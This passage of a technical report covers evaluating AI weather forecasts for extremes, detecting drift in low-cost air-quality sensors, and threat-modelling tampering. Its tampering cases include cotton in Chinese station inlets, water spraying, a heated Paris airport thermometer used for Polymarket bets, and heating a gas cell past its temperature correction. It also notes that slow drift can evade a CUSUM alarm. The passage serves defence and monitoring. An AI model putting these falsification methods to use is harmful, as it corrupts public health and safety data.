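Zhang later joined Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, in comparing several scores on the same forecasts for 2022. These are their results for heat records, pooled over lead times from one to ten days:

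| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally scored best when Biegert and colleagues evaluated forecasts only on the observed records. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error over all days, HRES did considerably worse than the learned models at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. An emergency service more concerned about missed heatwaves than false alarms might reasonably still choose HRES.

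*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to every model's forecasts, to separate the information in a forecast from its tendency to be too high or too low. After recalibration, learned models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

### Tests of probabilistic forecasts

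Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts whose spread represents the uncertainty. In October 2026, two groups compared such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts, using weather over land in 2022. Both found that the learned models forecast record heat better.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 (the predecessor of WeatherNext 3) and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of Google's GenCast. They took their records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021 and used a coarse 1.5-degree grid. In two-day forecasts, the four models' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, the advantage for heat shrank to 2–10%. For wind, three models were 16–19% better at two days, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

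*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) covers only heat, on a finer grid of 0.25 degrees and up to five days ahead. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 24%, and the operational version of GenCast improved it by 21%. Weather services usually correct a physics-based ensemble statistically before using it, and a standard correction of this kind improved the score by 14%.

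They also counted records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. These made up 39–45% of records for the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, which means much of the gap came from the physics-based ensemble having too little spread.

### How the reference data alter the ranking

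These tests need a reference temperature for every grid cell, but most cells have no thermometer, so researchers use either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which HRES starts. The two datasets often differ on which temperatures are records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

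Zhang and colleagues followed a common convention in their main comparison and judged each model against its own data: the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead scored the 2020 forecasts against one reference at a time, keeping the same ERA5 records throughout. The table gives root mean squared errors two days ahead:

| Records and reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
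|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| Heat, against the operational analysis | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |
| Wind, against ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s | 1.60 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| Wind, against the operational analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s | 1.53 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, changing the reference data moves HRES from last place to first, even though the forecasts and chosen cases stay the same. For wind, HRES ranks first with either reference, so the reference data can't explain the learned models' weakness there. The selection of record days could still explain at least part of it.

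Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, judging all of them against the same operational analysis. HRES still performed better on record-breaking events, but the comparison probably favors it because the analysis comes from the same forecasting system as HRES.

The probabilistic results also depend on which dataset is used to score the forecasts. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage for heat just above the record when scored against the operational analysis, though most regained it for heat further above the record. Wessel and colleagues' main results use the operational analysis, which was part of WeatherNext 2's training data. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at a lead time of three days, but the learned models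 did better at three and a half days, when it was daytime over most of the land.

Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. Of the station records, 50–52% were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The learned models still did better, but their advantage was smaller and they missed far more records than the gridded data suggested. The check isn't fully independent, because ERA5 and the operational analysis both use these stations' measurements.

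### Why the newer results don't prove unlimited extrapolation

Zhang and colleagues showed that single-value learned forecasts miss more record-breaking events than HRES does. The newer studies show that this need not hold for learned models that give probabilities, at least for heat in 2022. These results don't establish how learned models behave far outside their training data, and Wessel and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out limits.

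Records are rarely broken by a very large margin. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured this margin in units of the usual year-to-year variation in a month's maximum. At two units beyond the old heat record, the learned models' advantage in forecasts made two days ahead grew to 55–62%, but only 28 cases remained, some of them probably from the same heatwaves. On those 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on the ordinary CRPS. Its overall advantage came from assigning less probability to extreme heat that did not occur.

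The physics-based ensemble was also easy to beat at that level, since it forecast such extreme heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred in ERA5. By contrast, Wessel and colleagues found that records of any size occurred in the operational analysis about 1.5 times as often as the same ensemble predicted. The different thresholds and reference data may explain this discrepancy, but the discrepancy makes the ensemble a poor benchmark for extrapolation.

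A local record may still fall within the range of a model's training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Delhi, and a global model trains on data from both. WeatherNext 2 also trained on data up to 2021, while Wessel and colleagues' records end in 2017. Some of their record days may therefore have been cooler than days in its training data for the same place.

### A test for extremes

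A developer can test extrapolation more directly by leaving extremes out of the training data and then evaluating the model on them. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining weather models this way, and the same approach works for a sensor if some smoke was present while it was co-located with a reference instrument.

1. Choose the threshold in advance, such as the local temperature record or a PM2.5 level of 80 µg/m³.
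2. Remove every event that crosses the threshold from the training data, including the hours around it and the neighbouring locations, and retrain the model. Train a second model on data that lack the same number of ordinary events, to separate the effect of missing extremes from that of having less data.
3. Have both models give probabilities for the withheld events and for a set of ordinary days that neither trained on. Calculate the Brier and threshold-weighted scores over all of these days, weighting the two groups by how often such days really occur. Publish the numbers of misses, false alarms and separate events with the scores.
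4. Repeat the scoring against weather stations or reference instruments that the models didn't train on, after checking that their extreme readings are genuine and not an attacker's fabrications. The published readings also have to cover the full range, unlike Delhi's PM2.5 data at Diwali.

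## Detecting drift in service and recalibrating

A calibration model can pass every test before deployment and still become inaccurate within months. Most sites have no reference instrument, so the operator has to detect the problem from routine readings.

### How fast instruments drift

Both the baseline and the sensitivity of an electrochemical cell can drift. The data sheet for one nitrogen dioxide cell, DirectIndustry's *NO2-A4*, gives a baseline change equivalent to 0 to 20 ppb a year and a sensitivity loss of 20% to 40% a year. On a street where the level ranges from 0 to 35 ppb, an offset of 20 ppb would be more than half the range. A cell that has lost 30% of its sensitivity reads 28 ppb when the true level is 40 ppb.

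Those figures are for laboratory air, and cells can fail sooner outdoors. *Characterizing the Aging of Alphasense NO2 Sensors in Long-term Field Deployments* reports on 29 cells of two other types, which were run beside reference instruments in 78 co-locations between 2016 and 2020. Most cells stopped working after about 200 to 400 days of deployment, and none worked after 400. Failed cells still produced a signal, but it no longer followed nitrogen dioxide. The likely cause was that the built-in ozone filter wore out. The cell then responded to both gases, which adjusting the baseline cannot correct.

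Optical particle sensors seem to drift more slowly. Hayward and colleagues found only a few publications that report baseline drift in these sensors. Dust can't be the only cause of the drift, because cleaning an instrument does not restore its original baseline.

The best-measured drift rates are for PurpleAir sensors in the United States. *An analysis of degradation in low-cost particulate matter sensors* (deSouza, Barkjohn and colleagues, 2023) compared 151 of these sensors with reference monitors less than 50 metres away. After correction for humidity, the sensors' PM2.5 readings fell by an average of 0.12 µg/m³ a year relative to the monitors, and by 0.92 µg/m³ a year in hot, humid places. Errors seemed to grow faster after about three and a half years, but few sensors were that old.

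Sensors in water can drift within days. In *Not all those who drift are lost*, Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025) kept four dissolved-oxygen sensors in the same tank for 17 days. All four lost sensitivity, but by very different amounts, so a single drift rate for the whole type would have been wrong for most of them.

Satellite data can also change in a single step. On 25 January 2022, the European Space Agency updated its Sentinel-2 processing software, which began adding 1,000 to every pixel value, equal to 0.1 on a reflectance scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on older images would have received brighter inputs everywhere unless its operator subtracted the offset. Detectors in orbit age gradually, and engineers track this by measuring deserts whose brightness hardly varies.

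### Checks in order of cost

The simplest check compares duplicate sensors within a device, which requires no outside data. Each PurpleAir contains two identical sensing units, and deSouza and colleagues flagged any hour in which the two differed by more than 5 µg/m³ and by an unusually large percentage for that device. In data from 11,932 devices, about 4% of hourly readings were flagged after four years of operation. The researchers classed 240 devices as permanently degraded because at least 40% of their remaining hours were flagged. Owners may have taken other failing devices down, so the true rates could be higher.

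Two units can also drift together, and then they go on agreeing. The results by climate suggest that this happens:

| Climate | Change per year in the share of flagged hours | Change per year in error against a reference monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry | +2.09 percentage points | +0.08 µg/m³ |
| Cold | +0.74 percentage points | −0.27 µg/m³ |
| Marine | +0.41 percentage points | −0.13 µg/m³ |
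| Hot and humid | +0.34 percentage points | −0.92 µg/m³ |

In hot, humid places, flags increased slowly while the error against the reference grew fastest. This comparison is only suggestive because the flag and error data come from different sets of devices, as few PurpleAirs are next to a reference monitor. Still, agreement between two units is good evidence that neither has a blocked fan or an insect inside, but it does little to rule out ageing that affects both.

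The next check uses the hours when the air is cleanest. On a windy night with little traffic, nitrogen dioxide on a side street should fall close to the regional background, so an operator can check for drift by tracking the sensor's lowest night-time readings from week to week. If the background is 3 ppb and the baseline drifts up by 8 ppb, the sensor reads 11 ppb on such nights, which is easy to spot. If the sensor instead loses 30% of its sensitivity, it reads 2.1 ppb. That drop is hard to notice, even though a peak of 40 ppb now reads 28 ppb. The check can also raise a false alarm in winter, when still air traps pollution overnight.

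To detect a loss of sensitivity, the operator can compare the sensor's long-run distribution with that of a distant reference station in similar surroundings. The two will differ from hour to hour, but their means and spreads over a month should be similar. If they are not, the operator can rescale the sensor's readings, a method known as moment matching:

corrected reading = m + (s / s′) · (x − m′)

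Here x is one sensor reading, m′ and s′ are the sensor's mean and standard deviation over the month, and m and s are the station's. Suppose the station has a mean of 20 ppb and a standard deviation of 8 ppb, while the sensor has a mean of 26 ppb and a standard deviation of 6.4 ppb. A sensor reading of 34 ppb is 1.25 standard deviations above the sensor's mean, so it becomes 20 + 1.25 × 8, or 30 ppb.

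This method also removes real differences between the two places. If a new bus depot raises the level on the sensor's street by 6 ppb, the formula subtracts the 6 ppb as if it were drift. It can also make a dead sensor appear to work, because it scales random noise to the right mean and spread. The operator therefore has to check that the sensor's readings still rise and fall with those of its neighbours, a test that the worn-out cells in the ageing study would probably have failed.

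Returning a sensor to a reference station takes more work, because staff have to fetch it, and leaves its own site unmeasured in the meantime. But it shows the operator whether the baseline, sensitivity or noise has changed, and whether the cell still responds to the right gas. Because the sensor samples the reference station's air during the test, the operator can miss a change in the pollution mix on the sensor's own street. Two four-week co-locations a year also take up about 15% of an electrochemical cell's life, which Hayward and colleagues put at one to two years.

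The most expensive option is to bring a reference instrument to each sensor. Both then measure the air at the site, so this is the only one of these checks that can directly reveal concept drift there. But a visit of a few days covers only one spell of weather.

Some operators save money by carrying a freshly calibrated low-cost sensor from site to site instead. If it uses the same calibration model as the sensors it is compared with, it shares any mistakes in that model and can reveal only sensor drift. Bagkis and colleagues also warn that errors build up when an operator passes a calibration from one sensor to the next. If each transfer adds an error of 2 ppb, four transfers add √4 × 2, or 4 ppb, when the errors are independent, and 8 ppb when they all have the same sign. Operators can correct this by regularly taking the travelling sensor back to a reference instrument.

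### An alarm for small, persistent errors

Most of these checks produce a series of differences, and the operator needs a rule for deciding when they amount to drift. Suppose the operator estimates each day's PM2.5 at a sensor from nearby stations, and the sensor's daily difference from this estimate has a standard deviation of 4 µg/m³. The sensor then begins to read 2 µg/m³ too low. No single day looks unusual, because a shift of 2 µg/m³ is half a standard deviation.

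A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from day to day:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + dₜ − 1)

Here dₜ is the number of µg/m³ by which the sensor reads too low on day t, and Cₜ is the running total. The 1 is the allowance, which the operator subtracts every day so that ordinary errors don't pile up. Operators commonly set it to half the drift they want to detect. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold, here 20.

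If the sensor reads 3 too low on the first day, the total is 2. If it reads 1 too high on the second day, the total falls back to 0. If the next two readings are 6 and 2 too low, the total rises to 5 and then 6. While the sensor is healthy, the total keeps returning to zero. Once the sensor reads 2 too low on average, the total grows by about 2 − 1 = 1 a day and reaches 20 after about 20 days.

A lower threshold gives a faster alarm but more false ones. The table uses Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for this kind of alarm, and assumes that each day's error is independent and follows a bell curve:

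| Threshold | Average days to detect the drift | Average days between false alarms, one sensor | False alarms a year, 40 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 27 | 530 |
| 20 | 17 | 140 | 100 |
| 30 | 27 | 570 | 26 |
| 40 | 37 | 2,100 | 7 |

The average delay at a threshold of 20 is a little under 20 days because the running total can't fall below zero, which limits how much a run of high readings at the start can delay the alarm. With forty sensors, staff would visit a healthy sensor about twice a week at that threshold. Doubling the threshold cuts the false alarms to seven a year but adds about 20 days of bad data after each real fault. Detecting readings that are too high requires a second running total, which roughly doubles the false alarms.

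Real errors often persist for several days, for instance during still weather, so false alarms are more frequent than the table indicates. An operator can set the threshold more safely by running the alarm on a few months of past data from sensors known to be healthy.

The allowance also keeps the alarm from detecting slow drift. At the average PurpleAir rate of 0.12 µg/m³ a year, a sensor's error would take more than eight years to reach an allowance of 1 µg/m³, and at the rate for hot, humid climates it would take just over a year. An attacker who shifts readings slowly enough could avoid the alarm in the same way. The alarm therefore suits faults that develop over days or weeks, and only periodic comparison with a reference instrument will catch the slowest drift.

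### Separating sensor drift from concept drift

After an alarm, the operator has to find out whether the instrument or its surroundings changed. A single sensor that departs from its neighbours has probably drifted, but if many go wrong in the same week, the cause may be a change in the air or the software. Sensors from the same batch, installed on the same day, can also age together. A fresh sensor placed beside an old one for comparison should therefore come from a different batch, or at least have been kept in storage until then.

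A technician can test the sensor more directly, without the influence of its surroundings, by feeding it clean air and then air with a known concentration of the gas. If the voltages match those recorded when the cell was new, the cell is sound and the problem lies elsewhere. For a satellite map, the equivalent test is to run old images through the new software and compare the output with the original results.

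The timing of errors also helps distinguish an ageing sensor from a gap in the model's training data, because an aged cell doesn't recover. An error that disappears each winter and returns each summer suggests that the model lacks summer data. Errors can also follow the working week. In *Spectral analysis approach for assessing the accuracy of low-cost air quality sensor* (2023), Kumar, Senarathna and colleagues applied the EPA's national correction formula to PurpleAir data from the Chicago area. At one pair of sites, the corrected readings differed significantly from the official monitor's on weekdays but not at weekends. The researchers attribute this to a different mix of particles on working days.

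That explanation is plausible but not proven. The sensor and the monitor were up to 2 km apart, so weekday traffic near one of them could produce the same pattern, and weekends have fewer hours of data, which makes a difference harder to detect. At this pair, the raw sensor read about 40% too high and the corrected one about 30% too low, so a formula that works across a country can still be wrong for one city.

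A log of local events makes sudden changes easier to interpret. In their indoor study, Yun and colleagues recorded the state of the door and the number of open windows every half hour, and used this log to choose the periods for their test of abrupt shifts.

The distinction matters because the remedy for one problem can make the other worse. In the earlier example of newer engines on the Italian street, the benzene estimates become inaccurate even though the nitrogen dioxide cell is working correctly. Adjusting the cell's baseline until the benzene estimates looked right would make the nitrogen dioxide readings inaccurate too. The model needs retraining on recent data from a reference instrument that measures benzene.

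It is a mistake to retrain a shared model when only one sensor has drifted. Suppose five sensors share a model and one begins to read 10 ppb too low. Refitting the model's constant to all five would raise every estimate by 2 ppb. The faulty sensor would still read 8 ppb too low, and the four healthy ones would read 2 ppb too high. Correcting or replacing the faulty sensor avoids these errors.

### When to recalibrate

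The simplest policy is to recalibrate on a fixed schedule, but it is still unclear how often a sensor needs it (Gäbel and Hertig, 2026). Gäbel and Hertig tested a common ozone cell and a common particle sensor, and found that recalibrating during the season of use made them suitable for more purposes than a single calibration before deployment. A year between recalibrations would be too long for nitrogen dioxide cells like those in the ageing study, since many of those had failed by then.

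A fixed schedule calibrates stable sensors as often as unstable ones. Hurst and colleagues tested a schedule that adapts to each sensor while keeping the total number of calibrations the same. Every sensor gets a minimum number of calibrations, and the algorithm divides the rest in proportion to the uncertainty in its estimates of each sensor's current baseline and sensitivity.

For example, four sensors might share a budget that averages one calibration per sensor every 50 hours, with each sensor guaranteed at least one every 100 hours. The total budget is 0.08 calibrations an hour. The guaranteed minimum uses 0.04, and the algorithm divides the other 0.04 according to each sensor's share of the uncertainty. A sensor that accounts for 55% of the uncertainty gets 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.04 = 0.032 calibrations an hour, or one about every 31 hours. If the other three account for 15% each, each gets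 one every 62.5 hours. The actual algorithm moves towards these intervals gradually.

The table shows the root mean squared error over the four oxygen sensors, in percentage points of air saturation:

| Average time between calibrations | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.83 | 2.95 |
| 20 hours | 3.08 | 2.91 |
| 40 hours | 3.79 | 3.30 |
| 60 hours | 4.52 | 4.00 |

The adaptive schedule helped most when calibrations were scarce but did slightly worse when they were plentiful. Most of the gain came from the least stable sensor, whose error fell by up to 44%. These results come from four sensors in a tank at constant temperature, and Hurst and colleagues chose the algorithm's best setting on the same data, so a network outdoors might gain less.

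They also tried to correct the readings between calibrations by modelling how each sensor's baseline and sensitivity change over time. They compared this with keeping the last calibration until the next one. When the model could use calibrations from before and after a reading, the mean squared error fell by about 90% for the least stable sensor and by 17% to 27% for the other three. When it could use only past calibrations, as it would have to for live data, the error fell by 30% for the least stable sensor and barely changed for the rest.

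An operator can therefore correct old data much more reliably than predict future drift. Even linear interpolation between successive calibrations reduced the mean squared error by 15% to 31%. It makes sense to publish live readings as provisional and reissue them after each recalibration.

Recalibrating only after an alarm avoids visits to healthy sensors, but it leaves slow drift uncorrected when the drift is too small to trigger the alarm. If wildfire smoke or another real event set off the alarm, a model refitted during the event may be wrong once it ends, so the operator should establish the cause before recalibrating.

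Continuous recalibration from distant instruments needs the least labour. *A Scalable Calibration Method for Enhanced Accuracy in Dense Air Quality Monitoring* (Winter, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a network run from Berkeley, California, that measures ozone, carbon monoxide and two nitrogen oxides at dozens of sites. The method looks for periods when concentrations are uniform across the area, because any differences between sensors at those times come from the instruments. Comparing the sensors with each other can't reveal drift that they all share, so such a network still needs at least one trustworthy reference.

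A learned model can also calibrate a whole network at once. Yin, Gersey and Zhang (2025), in *In-field Calibration of Low-Cost Sensors through XGBoost & Aggregate Sensor Data*, trained one on 34 particle sensors in Antwerp, using each sensor's location, temperature and humidity. Its root mean squared error for PM2.5 was 5.2 µg/m³ on test data from Antwerp but 250.7 µg/m³ in Oslo. Brief retraining on local data reduced the error at new locations to 6.5 µg/m³ at best. The tests compare places, not time periods, so they give little evidence of how well the model corrects for sensor ageing. The model's listed inputs also include a reference reading, which a sensor in the field would not normally have.

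Yun and colleagues trained their model on the early part of their record and tested it on the later part, which is the right design for studying drift. But the particle sensor they used as a reference was a PMS7003, itself a cheap optical device. If it drifted in step with the sensor under test, the model's score would not show the drift.

None of these studies compares a fixed schedule, an alarm and continuous recalibration on the same network, so the choice depends mainly on which errors the operator can tolerate missing. With forty nitrogen dioxide sensors, an operator could reasonably compare them with a remote station every day, investigate alarms as they occur, and return every sensor to a reference instrument about every six months. The daily comparison should only raise alarms, because if it changed the calibration automatically, any fault or falsification at the remote station would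 carry over to all forty sensors.

Before adopting a new calibration, the operator can hold back the last week of co-location data and test both the old and new calibrations on it. If the new one isn't clearly better, the apparent drift may have been noise. An operator who keeps the raw voltages and every past calibration, with its dates, can reverse a bad update and recalculate the readings it affected.

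## Finding who gains from a false reading and protecting the instrument

Tampering usually benefits someone, so an operator can often predict which instruments are at risk, and when, by working out who would gain from a wrong reading. This doesn't help predict drift in an ageing sensor, which happens whether or not anyone benefits.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model starts with a list of every decision and payment that depends on the instrument. One air monitor might be used to check a city's annual pollution target, enforce a factory's permit and issue a daily health warning. For each use, the operator notes the relevant threshold and the period over which readings count, then asks who would gain if the reading were too high, too low or missing. It also helps to write down what those people can access and what they would need to know to interfere with the readings.

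Missing readings should be listed separately because they look like an ordinary fault. Under the Indian pollution board's 16-hour rule, someone could lower the published average without forging any readings by cutting a monitor's power during the eight most polluted hours.

The period over which readings count determines how long an attacker has to tamper with them. Suppose spraying water halves a station's particle readings. To lower the annual mean by 10%, an attacker would have to spray for about a fifth of the year, or 73 days in total. A single false peak can be enough to change the outcome of a bet on the day's highest temperature. If a thermometer read 5 °C too high for 12 minutes, the daily maximum could rise by as much as 5 °C, while the 24-hour mean would rise by 0.04 °C.

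Here is a threat model for four possible attackers:

| Who | Reading they want | What they can reach | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official judged on a pollution target | Low, or missing in the worst hours | Keys, staff, water trucks, sometimes the data system | Where the inlet is and which hours count |
| Factory operator | Low near the factory, or missing during emissions | The factory's own instruments, a monitor on its fence, the timing of production | When inspectors come and where the wind carries the smoke |
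| Bettor | High or low for a few minutes, depending on the bet | Any instrument close to a public road | Which station settles the bet and by what rule |
| Hostile state | Wrong or missing at a moment it chooses | Networks, suppliers, perhaps many stations at once | Possibly the model itself |

A factory operator may be able to hide emissions without touching any instrument, in ways that a lock on the monitor would not prevent. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reports that some Chinese firms evaded monitoring by operating only at night, and that the environment ministry accused firms in Henan province of supplying fraudulent emissions figures.

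The hostile state is the most speculative of the four. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) argues that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. The Chinese, Paris and Delhi cases below don't involve a foreign state. An operator of street sensors, unlike a national weather service, can reasonably give this row little weight.

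### Proven tampering at Chinese stations

China declared a "war on pollution" in 2014 and began to judge local governments more strictly on air quality. Wang Gengchen, an atmospheric physicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that this pressure was the main reason officials tampered with monitors. From 1 January 2017, a new interpretation of the criminal law made falsifying monitoring data an environmental crime.

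The first convictions came in June 2017, when a court jailed seven people for more than a year each. Two of them ran local environmental protection branches. According to Global Times, they had stuffed cotton into a station's sampling equipment to lower its readings. TRT World describes what appears to be the same case in Xi'an and adds that the officials removed surveillance tapes. Cotton acts as a crude filter, so an analyser behind it can correctly measure the air it receives and still report a level far below the one outside.

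Other officials changed the air around the equipment rather than the equipment itself. On 14 January 2018 the environment ministry announced that officials in the cities of Xinyu and Xinyang had sprayed water on air quality sensors. The two local governments dismissed or administratively punished those responsible. The ministry also said that such spraying disrupts monitoring regardless of whether the officials deny tampering or the data change noticeably. Under this rule, an inspector only needs to show that somebody sprayed the station, which is much easier than proving intent.

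Cold weather exposed a similar case in Shizuishan, in the north-western region of Ningxia. From 2 to 5 December 2017, a mist cannon sprayed the air around a national monitoring station on the roof of the environmental protection bureau. Water ran down the walls and froze, and photographs of the ice spread online. The authorities punished two leaders in charge of the cannon, according to ECNS, a Chinese state news site.

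A national inspection in December 2017 and January 2018 found that local officials in seven cities had interfered with monitoring. Inspectors also learned that seven people had broken into a station in Changde in January and that two of them had sprinkled water on the device. The ministry did not say whether the intruders were officials. It ordered stations to put up warning signs and keep unauthorised people away, and said it would regulate the use of mist cannons.

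The ministry also took a more ambitious step, bringing all 1,436 of its monitoring stations under central control and denying local authorities access to the equipment. This stops local officials from unlocking a station and stuffing cotton into the equipment, but it doesn't stop a truck from spraying water outside, and the break-in at Changde shows that locked stations are not always secure.

Wang Canfa, a professor of environmental law, saw the run of cases as a sign that the punishments were not deterring anyone. The cases could also mean that inspectors had started looking harder. None of the reports gives how much the readings changed, so it is unclear how much the false data distorted the pollution record.

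### Suspected tampering at a Paris airport

There is strong evidence of tampering in Paris, but nobody has proved it yet. Météo-France, the national weather service, runs an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Until 19 April 2026, the station's readings settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. People placed these bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where they trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs.

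On the evening of 6 April, the recorded temperature rose by about 4 °C in 12 minutes, reached 22.5 °C and then fell back, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes a second jump on 15 April. The temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was already falling when it rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C, again in 12 minutes. Each jump set that day's maximum, and Ta Nea reports that no neighbouring station recorded anything similar.

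Such a jump is profitable in the evening because most traders assume by then that the day's high is settled, so a bet on a different result costs very little. Bubblemaps, a company that traces cryptocurrency transactions, found that one trader placed bets shortly before the second jump and made 180 times the stake, according to Ta Nea. Insurance Journal reports that a trader made more than $21,000 that day by betting that 18 °C would not be the maximum. If these were the same bets, the stake was about $120.

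*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 from the first jump and $20,000 from the second. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than twice the usual.

People outside Météo-France raised the alarm. Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the reading on 6 April. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company, had set his phone to alert him to extreme temperature changes, according to Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which relays a New York Times report. His company certifies parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement crosses an agreed value, without any proof of loss, so he had a commercial reason to watch this station. Holders of such policies also belong in the threat model, because they could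 gain from a false reading in the same way as a bettor.

After its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that it had relied on the sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but it has not published those findings.

Hallali also pointed to a sudden drop in humidity on 15 April. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so heating air from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C without adding moisture would lower a relative humidity of 60%, for example, to about 44%. The drop therefore suggests that the air or the probe really warmed, which makes an electronic fault in the thermometer or a forged number less likely. It doesn't show what supplied the heat. NPR (2026) reported that forum users suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but this is speculation.

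If someone did tamper with the instrument, getting close to it would not have been hard. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that the newspaper Le Monde visited the site and found a one-metre fence beside a public road, no camera covering the area, and a small padlock fitted after the suspicions arose. A Polymarket administrator had earlier assured users that airport stations were better guarded than others.

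The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May 2026 and assigned it to OFAC, the national police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a 17 July statement by the French gambling regulator, ANJ. Its account of the inquiry mentions no arrest. Météo-France's complaint alleges interference with an automated data processing system, an offence that carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

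Tracing the winners may be difficult. According to NPR, the trader deleted their account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. ANJ criticises Polymarket for not verifying the identity of its French and European users. On 16 July ANJ ordered French internet providers to block the site, mainly because it promotes illegal gambling.

Polymarket did not reverse the payouts. On 19 April it switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget, another airport, so the result still depends on a single instrument. The incentive to falsify readings is growing. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) cites company figures showing that trading in weather and climate contracts on Kalshi, a rival market, grew by 500% in a year and is on pace for $1.1 billion annually.

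A false reading at an airport can also hurt people who have not bet on the temperature. Crews use it to calculate take-off distance and to decide whether to de-ice. A reading a few degrees too warm is probably harmless on a mild April evening, but near freezing it could lead a crew to skip de-icing.

### Alleged spraying in Delhi

The Delhi case is still an allegation by one political party against another. On 4 November 2026 the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which is in opposition in Delhi, accused the city's government, run by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), of having water sprayed around monitoring stations to lower their readings. The Tribune's *AAP alleges AQI data manipulation in Delhi, seeks independent probe* describes the party's complaint to the Commission for Air Quality Management, which oversees pollution control in the region.

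The complaint cites a video posted on 3 November that allegedly shows water being sprinkled at the station in Jahangirpuri, one of the most polluted parts of the city, and a second video from an AAP legislator. Saurabh Bharadwaj, the party's leader in Delhi, said he had publicised a similar practice in December 2025 and the government had failed to order a proper inquiry. He asked for an independent investigation and an audit of the Delhi Pollution Control Committee. In a separate complaint to the Central Pollution Control Board, he demanded criminal proceedings against the chief minister and the environment minister.

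Hindustan Times' *AAP alleges AQI data manipulation in Delhi, seeks legal action* reported no immediate response from the Delhi government or the BJP.

A video of crews spraying water near a monitoring station is weak evidence that they intended to manipulate its readings, because cities also spray water to control dust. Investigators could compare the crews' schedules with the stations' readings before, during and after each visit. They could also check whether crews spray near stations more often than on similar streets without them.

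The possible gain depends on how many stations were involved. Lowering one station's index by 100 points lowers Delhi's 59-station average by only 1.7 points, but would lower a five-station average by 20. Spraying one station in Delhi would therefore matter for the official index only when that index is very close to a threshold. According to the complaint, artificially low readings could delay emergency restrictions on heavy vehicles, industry and construction. A false reading would also immediately mislead residents who check their nearest station before going outdoors, however many other stations there are.

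### Heating a gas cell but not its thermometer

All of these methods act on the air, water or heat that the instrument is meant to measure. *HeatPulse*, a laboratory study by Morand, Boubrima and colleagues, showed that someone can also exploit the calibration formula. In experiments in Lyon in May and June 2024, the researchers heated the nitrogen dioxide cell of a low-cost sensor from 30 cm away, without touching the device or warming its thermometer.

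The formula from the start of this report shows why the temperature correction then fails. The cell's voltage depends on the temperature of the cell, but the formula uses the temperature that the thermometer reports. If C is the true concentration, the estimate P becomes:

P = C + k·(Tcell − Tthermometer) / S

Normally the two temperatures are equal and the second term is zero. With the earlier invented values, k is 0.75 mV per °C and S is 0.25 mV per ppb, so every degree of hidden heating adds 3 ppb. At 30 °C and 30 ppb, the cell gives 240 mV. Warming only the cell by 5 °C raises this to 243.75 mV, while the thermometer still reads 30 °C:

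P = (243.75 − 225 − (30 − 20) × 0.75) / 0.25 = 45 ppb

If the thermometer had warmed by the same amount, the correction would have subtracted another 3.75 mV and returned the right answer, 30 ppb.

The real cell behaved less simply. These are the shifts that Morand and colleagues measured:

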